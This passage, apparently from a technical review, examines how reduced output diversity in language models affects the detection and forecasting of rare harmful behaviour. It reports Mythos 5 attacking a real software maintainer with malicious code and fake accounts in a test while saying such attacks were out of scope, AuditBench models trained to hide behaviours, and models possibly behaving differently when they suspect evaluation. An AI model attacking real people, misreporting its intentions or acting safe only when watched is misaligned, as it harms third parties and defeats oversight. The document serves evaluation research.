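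A low-entropy policy could leave such a method with no texts to copy. Suppose a harmful output has to pass five stages, each with a 10% chance, so its probability is one in 100,000. In a run of 1,000 texts, about 100 pass the first stage, and copying them provides enough texts for some to pass the next. If the harmful output instead depends only on a first token with a probability of one in 100,000, about 99% of runs will contain no text that starts with that token. A model that almost always opens with the same refusal may be closer to the second case, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

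### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A deployed model receives far more prompts than any evaluator can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with the probability that each prompt in a small test set will produce a harmful output. It uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest probability among a much larger number of prompts.

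Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's probability $p_i$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p_i)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that near the top of many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Under this fit, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ for the riskiest prompt by a fixed factor.

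Suppose the harm probability $p$ is one in a million for the riskiest prompt in 100, and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. With ten times as many prompts, $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, it reaches 4.1 for the riskiest prompt in 100,000, so the forecast harm probability for that prompt is 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models, mostly using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict what would happen with 10,000 to 90,000. The misuse tests concerned instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The tests of misaligned actions used multiple-choice questions to check whether different system prompts would lead the model to seek power, preserve itself or copy itself elsewhere. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by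 a factor of ten. The baseline assumes that the scores of all prompts follow a normal distribution.

| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest harm probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts that induce one | 1.05 | 4.10 |

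An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some very large misses must account for much of the average. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through ten points is sensitive to which prompts are in the test set. They also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

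A forecast can be too low because a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test set. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's constructed experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. At that rate, a random set of 44 test prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while 891 deployment prompts have a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the forecast reflects only the ordinary prompts. This may explain why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues did better, since a model wrote all their prompts for a given substance from the same instruction. Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models to make the forecast more accurate. One version of this training, meant to change the model as little as possible, cut the squared forecast error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

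### Reading probabilities and counting samples

For most of the misuse forecasts, Jones and colleagues chose one harmful text in advance and computed its probability from the model's token probabilities. This takes a single pass through the model and works as well for a probability of one in a billion as for one in ten, so it can reveal a harm that would never appear in a sample.

In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers counted how many sampled outputs contained a revealing keyword. They drew 100 outputs per prompt, or 500 for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced any such output. Fitting the line requires ten prompts with non-zero estimates, because the score has no finite value at zero. With these estimates, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

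Neither experiment varied the policy's entropy. In the previous section's sharpening example, squaring and rescaling each prompt's probabilities cuts a 1% harm probability to about 0.01%. This suggests that an evaluator who counts harmful outputs among 100 samples would find none much more often if the policy had lower entropy.

The method works almost as well for someone who can read the harm probabilities. Squaring a small probability doubles $-\ln p$, which lowers every prompt's score by 0.69 and doesn't change the slope of the line. In the earlier example, the forecast for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 correctly falls from 1.7% to its square, about 0.03%.

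Measuring the probability of one text can underestimate risk, because a model can express the same harm in many ways. A low-entropy policy may put nearly all its harmful probability on a single wording. If the evaluator measures a different wording, its probability could be almost zero even though the true risk is substantial. This is again an inference, but Jones and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest importance sampling as one way to cover all harmful outputs.

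Angell and colleagues tried that combination. They took the estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and used the distribution to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the random split could put rewordings of the same request in both groups, which makes the task easier than predicting risk for new requests.

### Rare tokens and how to score an estimate

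Much of this work started from the simpler problem of estimating how often a random input makes a model output a particular token. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using models that always chose the most likely token, so all the variation came from the inputs. This is the limiting case of a low-entropy policy, in which sampling the same prompt again always gives the same output.

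Wu and Hilton used three small models with one to four layers and eight kinds of random input. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured with about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. Plain sampling would almost always return an estimate of zero with that budget, which gives no way to tell a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

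One approach, importance sampling, favoured inputs that raise the target token's score and then reweighted them. Another took the model's activations just before it chose a token, split each into two parts, and recombined the parts as if they were independent, turning $n$ observations into $n^2$ artificial ones. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

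Importance sampling fails if the search can't find an input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but anyone can estimate that hash's probability by treating the output as random. Extrapolating from activations could in principle work in such cases, because it doesn't need an example of the harm.

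These experiments show that the probability of rare outputs can be estimated even when a model always gives the same response to a given prompt. But they tested only single-token outputs, on inputs made of independently chosen tokens, whereas evaluators are concerned with long harmful answers.

Comparing such methods requires a score suited to tiny probabilities. Suppose the true probability is one in a million. Under squared error, an estimate of zero scores 81 times better than an estimate of one in 100,000, although it is useless. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $\hat p$:

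$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. It is a proper scoring rule, so reporting one's honest estimate gives the best expected score. Because an estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not normally know.

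Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced it with a proper scoring rule that stays finite at zero. For a single estimate, the loss is

$$\int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ limits the penalty for an estimate of zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much larger the penalty is for underestimating than for overestimating. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the two penalties are about equal. At $\alpha = 2$, with $\varepsilon$ set to zero, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss.

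On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. Parulekar and Liu's estimator searches the space of activations in stages of increasing rarity. With roughly equal penalties, it was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and about level with the earlier activation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the earlier method did best because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

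An evaluator looking for catastrophic harm may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates. How a comparison handles estimates of zero matters even more for a low-entropy policy, because any method that has to find harmful outputs will probably return zero more often. Excluding those estimates would make such a method look most reliable where it had stopped working.

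## Does reduced diversity hide harmful behaviour from evaluators?

When a harm is too rare to appear in a test, an evaluator may conclude that the model is safe. Low output diversity could make this mistake more common. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Training makes some harmful outputs rare without removing them.
2. Evaluators draw a few outputs from the narrowed policy and see no harm.
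3. After release, users draw far more outputs, or draw them under other conditions.
4. The evaluation therefore misses harm that later occurs.

Harmful outputs often remain possible after training, because a language model gives every token some probability and training seldom reduces an output's probability to exactly zero. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 in the formula for the optimal policy in the first section, a harmful output that starts with a probability of 5% and earns a reward one point below the rest ends up at about two in a million. Angell and colleagues conclude that many harmful outputs that are rare under a "safe" model would still occur at the scale of deployment.

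Low entropy doesn't imply that harmful behaviour has become rare. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) found that lower entropy went with more successful attacks in all four models it tested, with correlations between −0.61 and −0.84. The argument that reduced diversity hides harmful behaviour from evaluators applies only where it makes that behaviour rarer.

Evaluators also often draw few samples, especially from agents, because one run can take more than a hundred steps. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divided 122 runs among seven models, according to its *Incident Report*.

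### The same draws carry the same risk

A strong objection to this argument is that an evaluator and a user who send the same prompt to the same policy with the same settings get outputs from the same distribution. The share of harmful outputs in the test is therefore an unbiased estimate of the share in use, whatever the number of samples. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 outputs for the evaluator is just as rare for each user.

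The diversity of a policy's harmless outputs does not affect the chance of catching a harmful one. If each output is harmful with probability $p$, the chance of seeing at least one harmful output in $n$ independent draws depends only on $p$ and $n$. A policy with one stock refusal and a policy with a thousand different refusals are therefore equally likely to be caught by the same test if both produce harm 0.1% of the time.

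The objection can go further. The chance that a test of $n$ outputs is clean and the next output is harmful is

$$p(1-p)^n$$

This probability is largest when $p = 1/(n+1)$. For a test of 1,000 outputs, it can't exceed about one in 2,700, however the policy distributes probability across outputs. A policy that harmed users often would very probably have failed the test.

A predictable model may be easier to assess, since one output can show how it nearly always responds to a prompt. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a framework for judging when variation is desirable, argues that uniform behaviour is valuable for safety. The paper offers no measurements on this point, and the uniformity it describes is consistently safe behaviour however someone words the prompt. A low-entropy policy guarantees only that outputs to the same prompt are alike, so it can still refuse a request every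 time it is worded one way and comply every time it is worded another way.

The objection is correct when its conditions hold. The evaluation can mislead only if the test and deployment differ in something such as the number of outputs, the settings, the prompts or the model itself.

### Far more outputs than the test

Users collectively draw many more outputs than an evaluator, so somebody may encounter a harm that the test missed. If deployment produces $N$ outputs, the chance of a clean test followed by at least one harmful output is

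$$(1-p)^n\,\big[1-(1-p)^N\big]$$

The table gives the highest value this can take for any harm probability.

| Deployment outputs per test output | Highest chance of a clean test and later harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

These limits are the same for broad and narrow policies. Lower diversity matters only if it makes a harm rare enough for testing to miss but still common enough to appear in deployment. Suppose training cuts a harm from one output in 1,000 to one in a million. The chance that a test of 1,000 outputs finds it falls from 63% to 0.1%, but the expected number of harmful outputs in 10 million deployment outputs also falls, from 10,000 to 10.

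The test no longer works, although users are much safer. Whether this is a concern depends on the harm. Ten insults in 10 million outputs would trouble few people, but ten sets of usable weapons instructions could be a disaster. Forecasts that extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts, like those of Jones and colleagues, matter most for severe harms such as these.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much searching it can take to find a severe failure. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as severe. A random sample of 1,000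 of those transcripts would have about a one in 120,000 chance of including any of the four.

Four in 481 million isn't a useful harm rate, though, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to break into anything. All four incidents occurred after a misconfiguration connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. That connection probably mattered more than the number of samples.

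### Different settings, wording or instructions

If an evaluator tests a model at one temperature and users run it at another, the test can accurately estimate the rate of harmful outputs at its own temperature but misstate the rate for users. Suppose a harmful output depends on one choice between two tokens and has a 1% probability at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, its probability is about 0.01%, so a test there would understate the risk about a hundredfold. If the probability at 1 were 30%, the same test would understate it only by about half. A temperature mismatch can therefore distort the estimate most when the harm is rare. The error can also go the other way, since Larsen's models complied fully with harmful requests least often at the highest temperature.

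Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. Lower diversity could widen these differences. Suppose a model answers a request harmfully 1% of the time as worded in the test and 60% of the time when reworded. The table shows how these rates change if training squares and rescales the probabilities, as in the earlier sharpening examples.

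| | Wording in the test | Other wording | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharpening | 1% | 60% | 60 |
| After sharpening | 0.01% | 69% | 6,800 |

The sharpened model looks a hundred times safer in the test but is slightly more dangerous with the other wording. This is the best version of the concealment argument because the loss of diversity itself creates the misleading result. However, the example is an illustration, and real training may change the model's responses to the two wordings in other ways. For instance, preference tuning on both wordings could make the model safe with either one.

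A later change to the model can have a similar effect. Suppose one model produces a harmful output once in a million outputs and another once in a trillion. A test of 10,000 outputs will almost certainly find nothing in either. If fine-tuning then multiplies the odds of that output by 10,000, the first model will produce it about 1% of the time and the second once in 100 million outputs. Evaluators could not have predicted this difference from the original test, even though it was accurate for the original models.

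Reinforcement learning on a model's own samples can directly reward only outputs that the model produces during training, so it may never reward an output with a probability of one in a trillion. Supervised fine-tuning on outside examples doesn't have this limit, because developers can supply text that the model would almost never have written.

### Replays of one incident

In UK AISI's July test, agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but they also had access to the real internet. AISI found that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it accounted for nine of the 10 with unsanctioned actions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to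 a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case from just before the model submitted the code. They started from an automatic summary of the model's earlier work and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then continued for up to 50 turns while software simulated the results of its actions. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 per model. In 25 more replays, they added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack.

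| Starting point for Mythos 5 | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the task | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| Just before submitting the code, 16 clarifications | 25 | 25 (100%) |
| Same point, with an instruction not to attack | 25 | 3 (12%) |

The first row counts any unsanctioned action against real targets, while the other two rows count any continuation of the attack on the maintainer, including preparation. The original runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used.

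With the 16 clarifications in place, the model's decision to continue hardly varied, and a single replay would have revealed it. When runs started from the beginning of the task, only 21% contained an unsanctioned action, so five independent runs would have a 31% chance of showing none. An evaluator who sampled only from the later point, however, would not learn how often the model reaches it.

Anthropic's own replays show a similar pattern. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% after researchers added a warning about harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers inserted evidence that the targets were real. Information about real harm can thus have a larger effect before an attack begins than during it.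 *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays.

Mythos 5's answers about its situation were misleadingly reassuring. With enough clarifications, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it still attacked when the task resumed. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would cause real harm. Consistent answers to a question are therefore weak evidence about what a model will do during a task, because the question is a different prompt.

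They also tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios, with two to five repeats of each. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs. The rule of three puts Opus 5.5's rate below 1% if all the runs were independent, or below 3% if each scenario always produces the same behaviour.

However, these bounds apply only to the simulated test. The newer Anthropic models, including Opus 5.5, suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment evaluation. If they held back because of that suspicion, more runs of the same test would keep producing the same reassuring result. GPT-5.5 also never tried to deliver malicious code, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might sometimes try where an attack is easier.

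None of these experiments varied or measured the models' entropy. They are good evidence that harm can depend strongly on conditions, but they don't show that reduced diversity causes the dependence.

### Behaviour on prompts outside the test

Test prompts can also differ from deployment prompts in subject. If a few prompts almost always produce harm and the rest never do (an intraclass correlation close to 1), the evaluator needs new prompts.

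*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for detecting hidden behaviours, using 56 models that each have one of 14 such behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary replies, while others, such as secret loyalty to a country, may appear only in specific contexts. The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of implanting it with two kinds of training to stop the model from admitting it.

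This training made the models confess much less often. Yet on 50 scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour, every model still showed it more strongly than the original model did. Training had suppressed one sign of the behaviour without removing it, which supports the first step of the concealment argument. However, the case is constructed, because the researchers trained the models to behave badly and to conceal it.

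An investigator agent, itself a language model, then questioned each model and gave up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per model with each set of tools and counted a run as successful if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus unusual sampling methods | 34.5–35.0% |
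| Same methods, with a helper model writing diverse prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |

The unusual sampling methods, such as writing the first words of the target's reply or having the target continue plain text without a chat format, helped only when a helper model supplied a varied batch of prompts. This suggests that varying the prompts matters more than sampling from them in a new way. However, the batches also gave the investigator more prompts, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of quantity and variety.

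The gains came mainly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. One of the methods had a success rate of 83% to 87% on those models. Gains were modest on models that had learned from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. Diverse prompts can therefore still miss a well-concealed behaviour.

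A narrow set of prompts can make one behaviour easier to find and another harder. Petri used 106 starting instructions, many of them about opportunities for serious sabotage. With Petri's transcripts, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with ordinary chat. For a behaviour involving animal welfare, the investigator succeeded in 37 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, compared with 60 with ordinary chat.

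Sheshadri and colleagues didn't compare policies with different entropies, so their results show the danger of narrow testing but not whether low diversity adds to it. Lower diversity could make harmful behaviour harder to find by removing the occasional failures on neighbouring prompts that help guide a search, as sharpening did in the red-teaming example.

### When collapse makes harm easier to find

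Sharpening makes a model's more common behaviour even more common. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 60% of the time, collapse onto that answer raises the rate to 100%, so a single output reveals it. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* reports a similar collapse onto wrong answers in maths.

Unlike voting and semantic entropy, a judge that checks each output for harm doesn't need samples to disagree. But the evaluator has to include a prompt that elicits the harmful behaviour, and the judge has to recognise the harm.

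A judge that scores outputs one at a time can still miss the collapse in diversity. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title term for cases where a system is failing but every measurement in use looks normal. The blindness is "incidental" if evaluators could detect the failure with a known measurement they haven't deployed, and "structural" if no function of the available signals would reveal it. Bajaj lists mode collapse as one cause of such failures during training.

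Bajaj argues, without measuring it, that scores for single outputs don't reveal a collapse in diversity. If four different answers each score 0.9, a policy that gives each a quarter of the time has the same average score as one that always gives the first. Detecting the difference requires comparing at least two outputs. Bajaj also cites a measured case from Pandey, in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while its output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

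Evaluators who miss a loss of diversity can still detect harm, however. In the example of the four answers, a per-output harm score would flag any harmful answer. Measuring diversity would reveal the collapse, but not whether the surviving answer was safe.

Reduced diversity is itself the harmful behaviour when the harm exists only across outputs. Dhingra describes how models can erase social groups by repeatedly defaulting to the majority. For example, if a model writes short stories about surgeons and makes every surgeon a man, each story may be harmless, so a judge that reads them separately finds nothing wrong. In Bajaj's terms, the judge's blindness is incidental. Comparing the stories exposes the pattern quickly. If 30% of the surgeons should be women, a set of 20 stories would include none only 0.08% of the time.

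### An experiment that would decide the question

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes a policy's entropy while holding its harm rate fixed. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, the two changed together. It is still unclear whether losing diversity makes harm depend more on conditions, concentrates it on fewer prompts, or misleads auditors who choose their next prompt after reading earlier outputs.

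Researchers could test this by training a model to produce a harmless code word in place of harmful output, with a different probability on each test prompt. Software can recognise a code word exactly, so a judge's mistakes wouldn't affect the results. The researchers could then make a narrow version of the model by penalising entropy and a broad version by rewarding it, as Jin and colleagues did in their study of overconfidence. They would adjust the two versions until their code-word rates matched on each test prompt. Confirming a 1% rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 9,900 outputs per prompt, unless the researchers can calculate the rate from token probabilities.

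The researchers would first check that the two versions still differed in answer entropy. They would then change the temperature, prompt wording and instructions in the same way for both, and fine-tune both on the same unrelated data. If the code word's rate rose more in the narrow versions across many such pairs, the original test would have understated their risk because of reduced diversity. If the rates changed equally, the cause would be the difference between the original test conditions and the new ones, regardless of diversity. Testing on new prompts would show whether the narrow versions had concentrated the code word in fewer prompts.

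In a separate comparison, researchers would give auditors a fixed budget to find prompts that trigger the code word, without telling them which version they had. If the auditors' success rate fell from 36% to 26%, the researchers would need about 330 independent audits of each version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Repeated audits of one model aren't independent evidence about the effect of training, so the researchers would need many separately trained pairs of models.

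## Adding variation back, and what the added variation can show

An evaluator working with a low-entropy policy can get more varied outputs by raising the temperature, changing the prompt or using another model. The conclusions the evaluator can draw from those outputs depend on whether they still follow the model's own distribution or can be reweighted to do so.

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question, with probabilities of 99.9%, 0.09% and 0.01%, and the rarest is harmful. At a temperature of 1, the harmful answer appears about once in 10,000 outputs. At a temperature of 2, it appears about once in 104, so it is much easier to find. But an evaluator who reported that share as the harm rate at a temperature of 1 would overstate the rate 96-fold. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each harmful output by its probability at a temperature of 1 divided by its probability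 at a temperature of 2 (0.0104), which brings the estimate back to 0.01%.

Any source of variation can help find a failure, as long as the failure could also occur in use. Estimating how often a failure occurs requires samples from the model as deployed, or samples that can be reweighted to match it. Measuring the model's uncertainty is harder because its answers must vary more on questions it is likely to get wrong. Noise that affects every question equally makes the model look less sure of everything without showing which answers are likely to be wrong.

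Developers can also preserve variation during training, with entropy bonuses, max@k training or, for red-teaming attackers, rewards for new strategies. Samples from the resulting model need no correction, but they are evidence about that model, not the one it replaces.

### Higher temperature

The table shows what temperature does to the three answers if each is a single token.

| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Chance that ten samples all agree |
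|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 98.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 89% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 68% |

In real models, the gap in log-probability between the top two options can be even wider. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls. On some of their tasks, the log-probabilities of the top two options differed by more than 14, so a 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17, but the interface they used allows at most 2.

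A higher temperature also raises the probability of the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the example also has 50,000 nonsense tokens, each with a probability of one in a billion. Their combined probability is 0.005% at a temperature of 1, about 5% at 1.5 and 60% at 2. At a temperature of 2, the second and third answers have a combined probability of only 1.5%.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, prove that this cost compounds over longer outputs. They define diversity $D$ as the effective number of valid outputs, $e^H$, divided by the number of valid outputs that exist. Their theorem assumes that next-token probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next, and that valid tokens rank above invalid ones. At any temperature that keeps at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of outputs valid,

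$$D \le e^{-m\,c(\varepsilon)}$$

where $m$ is the number of positions with more than one valid token. The constant $c(\varepsilon)$ approaches $\ln 2$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, so in that limit every choice at least halves the diversity, and ten choices leave less than 0.1% of it.

In real models, nonsense tokens often rank above sensible ones, which limits filters that keep only the top-ranked tokens. Among settings that kept at least 80% of outputs valid, the best such filter raised the average distance in meaning between outputs from 0.25 to 0.33. A filter given the valid tokens for the first two positions reached 0.40.

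### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) leaves the token probabilities alone and changes the request. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the prompt asks for five jokes with a probability for each. The method builds on the finding, described in the first section, that annotators favour responses the base model already rates as likely. If that preference enters the reward with weight $\alpha$, and $R$ is the true quality of an output, the optimal policy becomes

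$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\big(R(y \mid x)/\beta\big)$$

Among equally good outputs, preference tuning then works like a lower temperature. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a 3-to-1 probability ratio between two of them becomes 729 to 1. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that asking for a list can get around this, because the most likely reply to a request for one joke is a stock joke, whereas the most likely list of five contains different jokes.

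Verbalized Sampling raised diversity of meaning by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 on poems, stories and jokes. After DPO, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model kept 24% of the base model's diversity on poems with ordinary prompting and 67% with Verbalized Sampling. Quality fell somewhat as the number of answers per request rose.

Most of the gain seems to come from asking for a list, not from asking for probabilities. On 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as naming a US state, 100 ordinary samples covered 10% of the right answers. Lists without probabilities covered 64%, and lists with them covered 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. The extra answers add little for best-of-n on factual questions, where the chance that at least one of five answers was right rose only from 43.0%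 to 44.8%.

*Verbalized Sampling* tested six models on 353 harmful requests. The models refused 98.2% of the requests when asked directly, and 97.5% to 97.9% when asked using the method, depending on which of three versions was used. The paper concludes that the method does not compromise safety. For an evaluator, the result also means that the added variety exposed very few extra failures. For instance, when the request was about starting a forest fire, the model gave several differently worded refusals.

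The stated probabilities are far from how often the model gives each answer. For US states, the paper compared both with how often each state appears in a large collection of web pages. The KL divergence from those frequencies was 0.13 for GPT-4.1's stated probabilities and 14.9 for its sampled answers, which named only a few states.

Jang and colleagues found a similar split on 100 opinion questions from US surveys. When GPT-4o played 100 respondents with different backgrounds, the average total variation distance between its answers and the real results was 0.46, meaning 46% of the probability was on the wrong options. Asking it once for the whole distribution of public opinion cut the distance to 0.22. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that most general-purpose models describe human behaviour more accurately than they simulate it.

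These descriptions are about the public, but an evaluator needs to know how the model itself behaves. GPT-4o can state a 70/30 split and still choose the same option every time. Stated probabilities therefore can't replace sampling for estimating a harm rate.

Stated probabilities are also not a reliable measure of a model's uncertainty. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that *Verbalized Sampling* checked them against the frequency of answers in a corpus, and a popular myth would score highly by that standard. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), probabilities estimated from repeated samples were better calibrated than stated ones for GPT-4.1-mini but worse for GPT-5.4-nano.

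### Steering away from repeated meanings

Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, push each new sample away from meanings that have already appeared, and then correct for the push. If $p$ is the model's probability for the next token and $S$ is the set of earlier samples, they draw the token with a probability proportional to $q$, where

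$$\log q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \lambda \max_{s \in S} E(y_{\le t}, s)$$

The score $E$ estimates how far the unfinished answer and an earlier answer imply each other, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. Importance sampling then reweights the finished answers. The table shows how well semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) for a tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 16 samples per question.

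| Question set | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 2 | Diversity-steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| AmbigQA | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Steering helped on three of the four sets, while the higher temperature helped on one and hurt on two. The TruthfulQA figures are far above the 0.54 to 0.58 in the studies described earlier, perhaps because Park and Cho graded each answer by how many words it shared with a reference answer. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons with other studies.

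The correction limits what steering can reveal. In the example with three answers, steering would make the two rare answers appear in the samples, but the weights would return their estimated probabilities to 0.09% and 0.01%. The semantic entropy would be 0.008, so the model would still look almost certain. Such small values can still be useful for ranking questions. Ten ordinary samples would usually give an entropy of zero both for this question and for one with a 99.999% answer, whereas accurate estimates can distinguish them. That helps only if entropy is higher on the questions the model gets wrong.

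Steering also takes longer because the samples must be drawn one at a time. The weights were reasonably even, and the effective sample size stayed above 40% of the number drawn.

### Listing the likeliest answers with beam search

Beam search also avoids repeats. It keeps the most likely partial answers at each step instead of drawing at random, so it ends with a set of different answers whose probabilities are known. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) found that 30% to 50% of ordinary samples were duplicates when answers were two to four tokens long. They replaced the samples with ten beam-search answers, weighted by probability, and measured how far these differed in meaning from the answer the model had given.

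Their main metric is the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality improves when an operator discards the most doubtful answers. It is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ordering. The table gives averages over six question sets.

| Model | Base: sampling → beam search | Tuned: sampling → beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.505 → 0.543 | 0.379 → 0.417 |
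| Gemma 3 4B | 0.630 → 0.650 | 0.206 → 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.477 → 0.478 | 0.327 → 0.355 |

The average gain from beam search was larger for tuned models (0.037) than for base models (0.020), as expected if tuned models repeat themselves more. But each tuned model with beam search still scored below its base version with ordinary sampling, so avoiding duplicates recovered only a small part of the difference. The gain also disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more.

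Fadeeva and colleagues also state that beam search is sure to have a lower squared error than sampling when the ten answers hold more than 84% of the total probability. This condition isn't sufficient, because the proof uses the largest possible sampling error instead of the actual one. Suppose the ten answers hold 87% and all agree with the model's answer, while everything else contradicts it. Beam search then has a squared error of 0.017, compared with 0.011 for sampling. For $M$ answers, a threshold of $M/(M+1)$ does guarantee the result, which is 91% for ten. A low-entropy policy should often pass this threshold on short answers, and the measured gains don't depend on the threshold.

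Beam search could also help estimate harm rates. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful outputs it returns for a prompt gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful output for that prompt. The bound will be far too low if the harm is spread over many unlikely wordings.

### Rewording prompts and mixing models

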